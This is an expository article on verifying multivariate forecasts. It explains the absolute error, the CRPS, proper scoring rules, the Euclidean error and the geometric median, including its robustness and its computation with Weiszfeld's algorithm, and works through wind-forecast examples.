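# Scoring forecasts of vectors: the Euclidean error, the geometric median and the energy score

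## What do the absolute error and the continuous ranked probability score measure?

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, write that its purposes are to measure how good a forecast is and to rank competing forecasts. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method, but economists, energy traders and epidemiologists face the same task.

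Many of the quantities that people forecast are vectors, such as the wind at an airport, which has an eastward and a northward component. Two common scores for such forecasts are the Euclidean error, which is the straight-line distance between the predicted and the observed vector, and the energy score, which applies to forecasts that attach probabilities to a range of outcomes. The Euclidean error extends an older score for single numbers, the absolute error, and the energy score extends another, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A lower value is better for all four, and most of the properties that make the vector scores work already hold in one dimension.

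### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast of the eastward component of the wind at an airport at noon tomorrow can take several forms. The component is measured in metres per second and is negative when the wind blows towards the west. A point forecast is a single value, such as 4. An ensemble forecast is a finite set of possible outcomes, called members, such as 2, 4 and 9, which users normally treat as equally likely. Weather centres usually produce the members by making small changes to their best estimate of the current atmosphere and running a numerical model from each altered start. A parametric forecast is a full probability distribution given by a formula with fitted parameters, such as a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 3.

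Forecasters often turn an ensemble into a parametric forecast because raw ensembles tend to be too narrow. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) examined 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, 48 hours ahead, from a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. The ensemble mean had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread of the members was only 2.13 millibars. They consider such overconfidence close to unavoidable, since an ensemble captures only some of the sources of uncertainty. The usual remedy is post-processing, which uses past forecasts and observations to correct the ensemble's bias and spread statistically. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues proposed a simple regression method for this, ensemble model output statistics, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics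 and Minimum CRPS Estimation*.

### The absolute error and the median

The absolute error of a point forecast x is |x − y|, where y is the observed value. If the wind turns out to be 5, a forecast of 4 has an absolute error of 1. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors over many cases.

Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution over outcomes, must report a single number x, and wants the lowest expected absolute error. Raising x by a small amount δ increases the distance to every outcome below x by δ and decreases the distance to every outcome above x by δ. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x, and raises it once more than half lies below. The best report is therefore the median, the value with half of the probability on either side.

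The three-member ensemble with values 2, 4 and 9 has median 4 and mean 5. Its members are on average (2 + 0 + 5)/3 = 2.333 from the median and (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.667 from the mean. But the mean has the smaller average squared error, 8.667 against 9.667 for the median.

For skewed quantities, the mean and the median can differ enough to reverse a ranking of forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day, which gave a mean absolute error of 0.97. A "pessimist" who reported 0.05 every day scored 0.96, slightly better. When the informed forecaster switched to the median, which was less than half the mean, the error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce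 the score in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the median.

### Proper scoring rules

A point forecast does not convey the forecaster's uncertainty. Judging an ensemble or parametric forecast requires a scoring rule, which is a function S(F, y) that assigns a number to a probability forecast F once the outcome y is known.

Write S(F, G) for the expected score of the forecast F when the outcome really comes from the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if

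S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

so that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that every other forecast has a worse expected score. For a forecaster who believes G, honesty is then the only report that minimises the expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier in 1950 with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and McCarthy, better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, with the first clear statement of the definition in 1956.

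The absolute error is a scoring rule when applied to the median of F. It is proper, as Pic and colleagues explain, but not strictly proper, because it depends on the forecast only through its median. A normal forecast with median 4 and standard deviation 1 gets the same score as one with median 4 and standard deviation 10.

Some plausible rules are not proper. The predictive model choice criterion, proposed in the 1990s for comparing models, adds the squared distance between the forecast mean and the outcome to the variance of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that wind speeds of 2, 4 and 9 are equally likely, which gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 8.667. An honest report has an expected penalty of 8.667 for the squared distance plus 8.667 for the variance, or 17.333 in all. If the forecaster instead reports that the wind will certainly be 5, the expected squared distance is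 still 8.667 but the variance is zero, so the expected penalty is halved. Gneiting and Raftery point out that, whatever the forecaster believes, reporting the mean as a certainty gives the lowest expected penalty.

For their real pressure forecasts, they turned each ensemble into a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the members, and looked for the r with the best average score. Since the ensemble was too narrow, a sensible r had to be above 1. All four proper scores they tried were best at such an r, which was 1.62 for the CRPS, 1.84 for the spherical score, 2.18 for the quadratic score and 2.41 for the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome). They also tried two improper rules. The plain forecast density at the outcome was best at r = 0.05, and the forecast probability of landing within one millibar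 of the outcome was best at r = 0.02. Tuning the forecasts by either rule would have shrunk the spread of an already overconfident ensemble almost to zero.

The proper scores also disagreed with one another. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. None of these normal forecasts was the true distribution, and different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. The logarithmic score led to the largest r because it very heavily penalises forecasts that made the observed outcome nearly impossible, and in some cases the five members had almost coincided.

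### The CRPS as an area between two curves

Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function of the forecast, that is, the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. Once the outcome y is in, the corresponding function is a step: 0 below y, and 1 from y onwards. The CRPS is the squared gap between the two, integrated over the whole axis:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. For the ensemble 2, 4, 9 and the outcome 5, the gap is zero below 2 and above 9, and in between the integral has three pieces.

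| Range of x | F(x) | Step at 5 | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 4 to 5 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 5 to 9 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 4 | 0.444 |
| Total | | | | | 1.111 |

The construction comes from the decision analysts James Matheson and Robert Winkler, who published it in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976) and explained their reasoning in an earlier research report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973). The scores then available for continuous quantities depended heavily on the forecast density at the exact outcome and gave no credit for probability placed close by. So they picked a threshold u and considered F(u), the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most u, which can be scored with any proper score for yes-or-no forecasts. The result depends on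 the arbitrary choice of u, so they integrated over all thresholds. With the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the 0 or 1 that occurs, this gives the CRPS. In a footnote they mention that a colleague named Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by another route.

The threshold view also explains why the CRPS is strictly proper. If the outcome really comes from G, the expected squared gap at the threshold x is

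(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The term G(x)(1 − G(x)) reflects how uncertain the outcome is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The squared difference is zero at every threshold only if F and G are the same distribution. The argument requires distributions with a finite mean, because otherwise the integral can be infinite.

### The CRPS as a difference of distances

For a long time users of the CRPS had to evaluate the integral numerically, which held the score back. A second formula changed that:

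CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|,

where X and X' are two independent draws from the forecast and E denotes the average over draws. The quantity subtracted, half the mean distance between two independent draws, is the spread term. Gneiting (2004), in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*, a workshop talk, derived the formula from results by the mathematician Gábor Székely.

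The two formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. A threshold x separates a draw X from y if X lies at or below x and y above it, or the other way round. This happens with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H, where H(x) is the step function at y. The threshold separates two independent draws with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second probability from the first gives F² − 2FH + H. Because H is always 0 or 1, H = H², so this equals (F − H)². Integrating over x gives the CRPS.

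For the ensemble, the members lie at distances 3, 1 and 4 from the outcome 5, a mean of 2.667. The nine ordered pairs of members, each member's pairing with itself included, have distances that add up to 28, a mean of 3.111, so the spread term is 1.556. The CRPS is 2.667 − 1.556 = 1.111, as before. (A correction for ensemble size, the fair score, treats the self-pairings differently.)

The CRPS subtracts half the mean distance between draws from the forecast because the mean distance to the outcome is improper on its own. Under the mean distance alone, a forecaster who believes that 2, 4 and 9 are equally likely would expect a score of 3.111 from an honest report and 2.333 from declaring 4 a certainty, and so would do better by misreporting. With the spread term, the honest report has an expected CRPS of 3.111 − 1.556 = 1.556, while the certain 4 still has 2.333. Subtracting the whole mean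 distance between draws would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

These results concern expected scores, so only averages over many cases are informative. On a single day a confident guess can score better. Here, a point forecast of 5 would have had a CRPS of zero, against 1.111 for the ensemble.

For a point forecast, every draw is the same number x, so the spread term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, |x − y|. The CRPS is a difference of distances, so it has the same unit as the data, such as metres per second for wind or degrees for temperature. Converting the wind from metres per second to knots multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change the rankings.

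These properties let us compare point and probability forecasts directly. The 2004 talk gives an example from a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, with forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead. In July 2003 the simplest method, which assumes that the wind will stay as it is, had a mean absolute error of 1.74 metres per second. A standard time-series model that issued full distributions had a CRPS of 1.10, and a more elaborate one that also used weather observations from nearby sites had 0.95. Part of the improvement comes from more accurate point forecasts, which had mean absolute errors of 1.50 and 1.33 for the two models, and the rest comes from stating the uncertainty.

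### The formula for a normal forecast

For some parametric forecasts the CRPS has a closed formula. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ be the forecast error in standard deviations. Then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. The normal forecast with mean 5 and standard deviation 3 scores 0.701 if the outcome is 5 and 1.807 if it is 8. Far from the mean the score grows in proportion to the error, whereas the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with its square, so a few bad misses dominate an average CRPS less.

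If the normal forecast is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is σ/√π, or 1.693 in the example. The best point forecast is the median, whose expected absolute error is σ√(2/π), or 2.394. The expected CRPS is therefore about 29 per cent lower than the expected absolute error. The wind-farm models had similar gaps, with a CRPS 27 and 29 per cent below their mean absolute errors.

The distance formula also extends to vectors more easily than the integral does, because a vector has no single axis along which to add up the gaps. Gneiting and Raftery give a version of the integral with a joint threshold for all components, but it requires choosing a weight for each combination of thresholds. The distance formula requires only a way to measure how far apart two outcomes are. Replacing |X − y| and |X − X'| with the straight-line distances between the vectors gives the energy score.

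## How is the absolute error extended to vectors, and what is the median of a set of vectors?

Straight-line distance also measures the error of a single predicted vector. If a forecaster predicts the wind vector x and the observed wind is y, the Euclidean error is

‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²),

and a vector with more components has more terms under the root. Suppose the forecast is 4 metres per second eastward and 1 northward, and the wind turns out to be 1 eastward and 5 northward. The two components are off by 3 and 4, so the Euclidean error is 5 metres per second. With only one component the formula reduces to the absolute error.

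Over n cases, forecasters report the average (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖, which some papers call the bivariate or multivariate mean absolute error. In *Bivariate ensemble model output statistics approach for joint forecasting of wind speed and temperature*, Baran and Möller (2015) abbreviate it to EE and compute it for the median and the mean of each forecast distribution.

The Euclidean error of a vector forecast is different from the error in its length. If the forecast wind is 5 metres per second towards the east and the actual wind is 5 metres per second towards the west, the speed is right but the Euclidean error is 10 metres per second. By the triangle inequality, the error in speed is never larger than the Euclidean error. METplus' *Vectors and Vector Statistics*, an appendix to the manual of a software package for checking weather forecasts, warns that verification studies do not always make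 clear which of the two errors they report.

### Squared and componentwise errors

METplus summarises the same distances with the root mean squared vector error, which is the square root of the average squared distance. The appendix lists no average of the unsquared distances. Squaring gives large errors more weight. If the Euclidean errors in two cases are 1 and 7, their mean is 4 and their root mean square is 5.

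Squaring also changes which forecast is best. Let the outcome Y have mean vector μ. For any point forecast x,

E‖Y − x‖² = E‖Y − μ‖² + ‖x − μ‖²,

because the cross term averages to zero. The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when x = μ, so the best report is the mean. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives this decomposition to show that the squared distance is strictly consistent for the mean. A loss is strictly consistent for a quantity if reporting the true value of that quantity has a lower expected loss than any other report.

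Another option is to add up the absolute errors of the components, which gives the city-block distance. For misses of 3 and 4 it is 7. Each component contributes its own absolute error, so the best report is the componentwise median, the vector made up of each component's median. The city-block distance depends on the direction of the axes. A miss of 5 metres per second due east counts as 5, but a miss of the same length towards the north-east counts as 7.07.

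The three measures are not comparable with one another. If the errors in the two components are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 3, the mean Euclidean error is 3.76, the root mean squared vector error is 4.24 and the mean city-block distance is 4.79.

### The geometric median

The geometric median of a sample x₁, …, xₙ is the point m that minimises Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖. For a distribution, it is the point m that minimises E‖Y − m‖, where Y is a draw from the distribution. This expectation is the expected Euclidean error of a forecaster who reports m when the outcome comes from that distribution, so the geometric median is the best report under the Euclidean error.

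The Euclidean error is a proper scoring rule when applied to the geometric median of a probability forecast, but like the absolute error, it is not strictly proper.

Vardi and Zhang (2000), in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, trace the minimisation problem to Fermat in the early seventeenth century. In industry it is named after Alfred Weber, who published on the location of industries in 1909. For example, if a warehouse needs to make one trip a day to each customer, and the cost of a trip is proportional to its length, the cheapest site for the warehouse is the geometric median of the customers' locations. Statisticians also call this point the spatial median or the L1-median.

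### A triangle of three forecasts

Suppose an ensemble contains three wind forecasts, which are calm, 1 metre per second eastward, and 1 metre per second northward. As vectors these are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the corners of a right-angled triangle. Their mean, componentwise median and geometric median are three different points.

| Point | Coordinates | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Sum of city-block distances |
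|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333) | 1.962 | 1.333 | 2.667 |
| Componentwise median | (0, 0) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Geometric median | (0.211, 0.211) | 1.932 | 1.423 | 2.423 |

Each point is best under one of the measures, but the differences under the Euclidean error are small. The mean is 1.6 per cent worse than the geometric median, and the componentwise median is 3.5 per cent worse. A verifier would need many cases to detect gaps this small in real data.

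The componentwise median also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose an airport's runway points north-east and the forecaster describes the wind by its components along and across the runway, which amounts to rotating the triangle by 45 degrees. The three members become (0, 0), (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), and their componentwise median is (0.707, 0). In the original axes this is (0.5, 0.5), the point halfway between the eastward and northward forecasts, with a summed distance of 2.121. So the same three forecasts have a componentwise median of no wind in the original axes and a wind of 0.707 metres per second towards the north-east in the runway axes.

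The geometric median is the same wind in both sets of axes, because a rotation does not change distances. It lies 0.299 metres per second along the runway axis, which is (0.211, 0.211) in the original axes.

Welk (2019), in *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis*, traces the componentwise median to 1902, when Hayford used the medians of geographical coordinates to locate the centre of the US population. Statisticians soon noticed that this median depends on the coordinate system and began to look for one that does not. Shin and Oh (2025), in *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces*, also count the geometric median's behaviour under rotation as an advantage over componentwise medians.

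### Existence and uniqueness

A geometric median always exists. The expected distance E‖Y − m‖ is continuous in m, and by the triangle inequality it is at least ‖m‖ − E‖Y‖, so it grows without limit as m moves away from the origin. It therefore attains its minimum within a bounded region.

This argument assumes that E‖Y‖ is finite. *The spatial median* (2005), notes for a statistics course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids the assumption by minimising the average of ‖Y − m‖ − ‖Y‖ instead. This difference is at most ‖m‖ in absolute value, so its average always exists. The subtracted term does not depend on m, so the minimiser is unchanged when E‖Y‖ is finite.

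In one dimension the median need not be unique. For the values 2, 4, 7 and 9, any number from 4 to 7 minimises the summed distance. In two or more dimensions there can be more than one median only if all the probability lies on a single straight line. Suppose that two different points s and t both had the lowest expected distance. Along the segment from s to t, the distance to an outcome on the line through them either changes at a constant rate or falls at a constant rate and then rises at the same rate. The distance to an outcome off the line curves upwards everywhere along the segment. If such outcomes have any probability, the expected distance must be strictly lower between s and t than at either end, which contradicts the assumption.

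The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave this proof for finite samples in 1948. Milasevic and Ducharme (1987), in *Uniqueness of the Spatial Median*, proved uniqueness for every probability distribution that does not lie on a line. So the best report under the Euclidean error is nearly always a single vector. The most common exception is an ensemble with two members, because every point on the segment between them has the same summed distance to the two.

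### The balance condition

Moving the point m by a small distance δ straight towards a member shortens the distance to that member by δ. If the direction of movement makes an angle θ with the direction to the member, the distance shrinks by about δ cos θ. For a given δ, this approximate change depends only on θ, not on how far away the member is.

To add up these effects, draw from m an arrow of length one towards each member. If the arrows do not cancel, moving m in the direction of their sum lowers the summed distance. If m is not itself a member, it is therefore the geometric median exactly when

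Σ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0.

In one dimension every arrow is +1 or −1, so the condition means that equally many members lie on each side of the median. For a distribution, the average arrow must be zero.

In the triangle, the arrows of length 1 from the geometric median (0.211, 0.211) toward the corners are (−0.707, −0.707), (0.966, −0.259) and (−0.259, 0.966), which add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length can add up to zero only if they are 120 degrees apart, so each side of the triangle spans an angle of 120 degrees as seen from the geometric median.

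The condition changes if m is one of the members. Moving a distance δ away from that member adds δ to the sum of distances, and it reduces the total distance to the other members by at most δ times the length of their summed unit arrows. A member is therefore the geometric median when the unit arrows to all the others have a sum no longer than 1, or no longer than k if k members coincide there.

For a triangle, the two unit arrows from a corner with angle θ have a sum of length 2 cos(θ/2), which is at most 1 when θ is 120 degrees or more. In the example, the angle at (0, 0) is 90 degrees and the sum has length 1.414, so the calm forecast is not the geometric median. If the northward forecast were (−1, 1) instead of (0, 1), the angle would be 135 degrees, the sum would have length 0.765, and the calm forecast would be the geometric median.

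Welk also gives the rule for four members in a plane. If they are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the geometric median is the point where the diagonals cross, because the arrows to opposite corners cancel. If one member lies inside the triangle of the other three, that member is the geometric median.

Vardi and Zhang note that a point with at least half of the total weight is always the geometric median. It meets the condition for a member because the arrows to the other points cannot add up to more than the remaining half. A rare event may therefore have no effect on the best point forecast under the Euclidean error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55 per cent chance to calm weather and a 45 per cent chance to a wind of 20 metres per second towards the north-east. The best point forecast under the Euclidean error is no wind. The best forecast under the squared error is a wind of 9 metres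 per second towards the north-east, which the forecaster is certain will not occur.

### How the geometric median differs from the mean

For a distribution that is symmetric about a centre, such as a bivariate normal distribution, the arrows from the centre cancel in opposite pairs. The geometric median then equals the mean, so the Euclidean error and the squared error have the same best forecast. The median and the mean can differ when the distribution is skewed. For example, Baran and Möller's distribution of wind speed and temperature is a normal distribution with the negative speeds cut off, which makes it asymmetric.

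The gap between the two points depends on the number of components and on how they vary together. Schwank and Drton (2025), in *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, studied vectors in which each component depends only on a fixed number of neighbouring ones. With p components, they proved that each coordinate of the geometric median differs from the mean by at most a constant divided by p. For independent components, the gap is approximately

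E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)³] / (2pσ²),

where σ² is the average variance of the components. The numerator measures how skewed component i is, and the geometric median lies on the side away from the longer tail. The intuition is that the distance ‖X − m‖ adds up many components, so no single component affects it much. Dividing by it then has almost the same effect as dividing by a constant, and dividing by a constant would make the balance condition a condition for the mean. Their simulations agreed with the theory, although with heavy-tailed Pareto components the total distance between the two points shrank rather slowly.

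If a vector has 100 independent components, each with an exponential distribution with mean 1 and median 0.693, the formula puts every coordinate of the geometric median at about 0.99, very close to the mean. If all 100 components always take the same value, the outcomes lie on a line, and every coordinate of the geometric median is 0.693. Only the dependence between the components differs between the two cases. A forecaster can therefore find the mean or the componentwise median from the separate distribution of each component, but needs the joint distribution to find the geometric median. Even so, the Euclidean error is a weak test of the forecast dependence, because it uses only one point of the forecast.

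### Changes of units and axes

The geometric median moves with the data if one shifts, rotates or reflects them, or multiplies all components by the same factor, as when converting both components of the wind from metres per second to knots. Welk notes that the geometric median does not follow any wider class of transformations. Unlike the geometric median, an ordinary median follows every increasing transformation, so the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median (for an odd number of values).

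Rescaling only one axis changes the geometric median. Suppose the first component of the three members is a temperature and the second a pressure in kilopascals. Converting the pressure to hectopascals multiplies it by ten, so the members become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Their geometric median is (0.447, 0.286), which is (0.447, 0.029) after converting back to kilopascals, whereas the original median was (0.211, 0.211). The change of unit makes pressure count for much more in every distance, so the median's pressure is now close to 0, the pressure that two of the three members share.

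Welk concludes that the geometric median is not a sound choice for quantities with different units, and suggests the componentwise median, which does not change when each axis is rescaled separately. Baran and Möller's Euclidean error is open to this objection because it combines metres per second with kelvins. The objection does not arise for the two components of a wind vector, which share a unit and have a natural notion of distance.

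### Robustness

The balance condition depends only on the directions from the geometric median to the members, so moving a member farther out in the same direction does not change the median. For example, if the eastward forecast in the triangle were ten times as far from the geometric median (0.211, 0.211) in the same direction, at (8.10, −1.90), the median would not change, but the mean would move from (0.333, 0.333) to (2.70, −0.30).

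Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data whose corruption can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. For the mean of n vectors it is 1/n, since a single bad vector is enough. For the geometric median it is one half in large samples. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) cites a 1991 result of Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw that no estimate that shifts along with the data can have a higher breakdown point.

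*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), a paper on combining the results of many computers when some are faulty, gives an explicit bound on how far the geometric median can move when fewer than half of the vectors are corrupt. Suppose B of n vectors are corrupt. Let c be the average of the other vectors, s their mean distance from c, and D the distance from c to the geometric median. The proof compares two sums of distances.

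By definition, the summed distance from the geometric median to all vectors is no larger than the summed distance from c. Each sound vector is at least D minus its own distance from c away from the geometric median. Each corrupt vector is at least its distance from c minus D away. Putting these into the comparison, the distances between c and the corrupt vectors appear on both sides and cancel, so it does not matter how far away the corrupt vectors are. What remains is

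D ≤ 2s (n − B)/(n − 2B).

In an ensemble of 50 members with 10 corrupt ones, the geometric median is at most 2.67 s from the average of the sound members. With 20 corrupt members the limit is 6 s, with 24 it is 26 s, and with 25 there is no limit.

This protection applies to whole vectors. Schwank and Drton note that the geometric median is not always robust when errors affect single components in different vectors. If each of 50 members forecasts the wind at 100 stations and each has a bad value at a different station, every member is corrupt and the bound does not apply. The componentwise median would still be robust, because at most one of the 50 values at any station is bad.

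### Other medians of vectors

Fischer, Mosler and colleagues (2016) write in *Computing the Oja Median in R* that no known extension of the median to vectors keeps all the properties of the one-dimensional median. Two well-known alternatives move with the data under any invertible linear transformation, including separate rescaling of the axes.

The half-space median, which the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1975, generalises the idea of having as many points on one side as on the other. The depth of a point in the plane is the smallest number of members on either side of any line through it, with members on the line counted on both sides. The half-space median is the set of deepest points. In the example, every point of the triangle has a line through it with only one corner on one side, and no line through it leaves a side without a corner. Every point of the triangle has depth 1,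 so the half-space median is the entire triangle.

The Oja median, which Hannu Oja introduced in 1983, replaces the distance between two numbers, which is the length of an interval, with the area of a triangle in the plane. It minimises the summed area of all triangles formed by the point itself and two members. With k components, it uses k members at a time and the volume of the shape that they span with the point. For three members, every point inside their triangle gives the same minimum total area, 0.5 in the example, so the Oja median is also the entire triangle.

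| Centre | Value in the triangle example | Moves with rotation | Moves with separate rescaling of axes | Breakdown point with two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333) | Yes | Yes | 1/n |
| Componentwise median | (0, 0) | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Geometric median | (0.211, 0.211) | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Half-space median | Every point of the triangle | Yes | Yes | 1/3 |
| Oja median | Every point of the triangle | Yes | Yes | 2/(n + 2) |

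Fischer and colleagues give the breakdown points of the half-space and Oja medians. For vectors with k components, the half-space median has a breakdown point of 1/(k + 1), so it becomes less resistant to corrupt vectors as k grows. But Chen and Tyler (2002), in *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median*, found it highly robust by other criteria, including the largest bias that a given share of bad data can cause. The Oja median offers little protection, since two corrupt members in an ensemble of 50 are enough to make it break down.

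With the half-space median or the Oja median, an analyst verifying forecasts would have a point forecast that does not depend on the choice of units, but would lose the simple score. The Euclidean error compares one forecast with one outcome, and the geometric median minimizes its average over cases. The half-space median is defined by counts over half-planes, which give no penalty for a single outcome. The Oja median of a distribution is defined using k independent draws from it, but each weather case has only one outcome.

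*Recursive estimation of the Oja median and related simplex medians* (2026) places the geometric and Oja medians in one family, whose members differ in how many observations they combine at a time. The geometric median uses one, the Oja median uses as many as there are components, and the others use numbers in between. Only the sum that defines the geometric median can therefore be turned directly into an average over cases with one observation each. This sum also takes little computation. For an ensemble of 50 forecasts with ten components each, it has 50 distances, whereas the sum for the Oja median has more than ten billion volumes.

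Another proposal is to transform the members so that their components have equal variance and no correlation, find the geometric median and transform it back. This standardised median does not depend on the units, and Welk shows that for three members it is always the mean. But it cannot replace the geometric median in verification, because no penalty for a single outcome has it as the unique best report.

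The reason is that an expected penalty is an average over outcomes, so a report that is best under each of two distributions is also best under any mixture of them. The three corners of the triangle have the standardised median (0.333, 0.333). So do the four outcomes (0.333 ± 10, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.333 ± 1), because they are symmetric about that point. But in an equal mixture of the two distributions, the four outcomes stretch the data along the first axis. Standardising then shrinks that axis, so the arrows to the corners of the triangle no longer cancel and the standardised median of the mixture lies elsewhere.

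A verifier can avoid this problem by fixing the scale of each component before seeing the forecasts, for example by dividing each component by its typical variation in past observations. The Euclidean error of the rescaled vectors is again an average over single outcomes, and the best report under it is the geometric median in the rescaled units.

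## How is the geometric median computed?

The geometric median of an ensemble is the point with the smallest summed distance to the members. Computing it usually takes repeated steps, each closer to the answer, whereas the mean takes one round of additions and the median of a list of numbers takes one sort. The standard method dates from 1937 and fits in a few lines of code, but it breaks down if a step lands exactly on a member. This can easily happen with forecasts, for instance when several members predict no rain at all.

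### Why there is no general formula

Some small cases have exact solutions. For a triangle whose angles are all less than 120 degrees, the physicist Evangelista Torricelli found a ruler-and-compass construction in the seventeenth century. If an equilateral triangle is drawn outwards on each side, the circles through the corners of the three new triangles meet at the geometric median. For the members (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates of the geometric median are (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.211.

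Bajaj (1988) proved in *The Algebraic Degree of Geometric Optimization Problems* that, with five or more points in the plane or four or more in three dimensions, the median's coordinates cannot in general be calculated from the data by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking roots.

The proof for the plane uses one example, with points at (3, 0), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−3, 0) and a fifth on the vertical axis, such as (0, 5). By symmetry the median is also on that axis, at some height y. Minimizing the summed distance gives an equation in y with two square roots, and squaring it repeatedly produces a polynomial of degree eight with whole-number coefficients. Bajaj showed that this polynomial does not factor and that its solutions have the most complicated symmetry possible for that degree. Galois theory, which links the symmetry of an equation to its solvability, then rules out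 a formula with roots.

The number is easy to approximate, and y is about 2.813. The distance to a member is a convex function of position, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so a search for the smallest summed distance can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point overall. *Geometric Median Matching*, a 2025 paper on selecting subsets of noisy data, notes that convexity allows iterative methods to reach any desired precision.

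### Weiszfeld's algorithm

By the balance condition, the median m satisfies Σ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0. Let wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − m‖. The condition becomes Σ wᵢxᵢ = m Σ wᵢ, or

m = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The geometric median is thus a weighted average of the members, in which nearer members have larger weights. This does not give m directly, because the weights depend on m. Weiszfeld's algorithm starts with a guess for m, calculates the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats.

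In the triangle, suppose the first guess is the mean, (0.333, 0.333). It lies 0.471 from (0, 0) and 0.745 from each of the other two members, so the weights are 2.121, 1.342 and 1.342. Each coordinate of the next guess is 1.342/(2.121 + 1.342 + 1.342) = 0.279. This guess is closer to (0, 0), so the weight of that member rises, and later guesses move closer to the median.

| Step | Each coordinate | Weight of (0, 0) | Weight of each other member | Summed distance |
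|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 2.121 | 1.342 | 1.962 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 2.532 | 1.294 | 1.941 |
| 2 | 0.253 | 2.798 | 1.268 | 1.935 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 2.975 | 1.252 | 1.933 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 3.175 | 1.237 | 1.932 |
| Limit | 0.211 | 3.346 | 1.225 | 1.932 |

The summed distance never rises from one step to the next. Let b be a member's distance from the current guess and a its distance from any other point. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, a is at most (a²/b + b)/2, with equality when a = b. Adding this up over the members gives a sum of weighted squares, plus a constant, that is never below the summed distance and equals it at the current guess. The weighted average minimizes this upper bound, so the summed distance there cannot exceed its current value. In their survey *Weiszfeld’s Method*, Beck and Sabach (2015) use this argument to show that the summed distance strictly falls until the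 guess reaches the median, provided that no guess coincides with a member. They also show that each step moves the guess straight downhill on the summed distance, by 1/Σ wᵢ times the slope.

Endre Weiszfeld was 16 when the method appeared in 1937. He used the sequence of guesses in one of his three proofs of a theorem that Sturm had already established in 1884, and was not trying to design an algorithm. Others rediscovered the method several times. Around 1960, Harold Kuhn, a mathematician at Princeton, gave a talk in Budapest about his own version. Afterwards, a member of the audience wrote "VAZSONYI", the name Weiszfeld had since adopted, on the blackboard.

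### When a guess lands on a member

If the first guess is the componentwise median of the triangle, (0, 0), its distance to the member at that point is zero, so that member's weight is infinite. The original algorithm then either divides by zero or, if programmed to stay there, stops with a summed distance of 2.000 instead of the minimum, 1.932.

A guess can also land on a member later. Kuhn's example has six points at (±2, 0), (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), whose median is the origin. If the first guess is (1.6213, 0), the next is exactly (1, 0), which is a member. Kuhn believed that such starting points could always be listed one by one, but in 1989 Chandrasekaran and Tamir found a three-dimensional case where they fill a circle. In 1995 Brimberg proved Kuhn's claim for cases where the members do not all lie in a lower-dimensional flat space, such as a plane within three dimensions.

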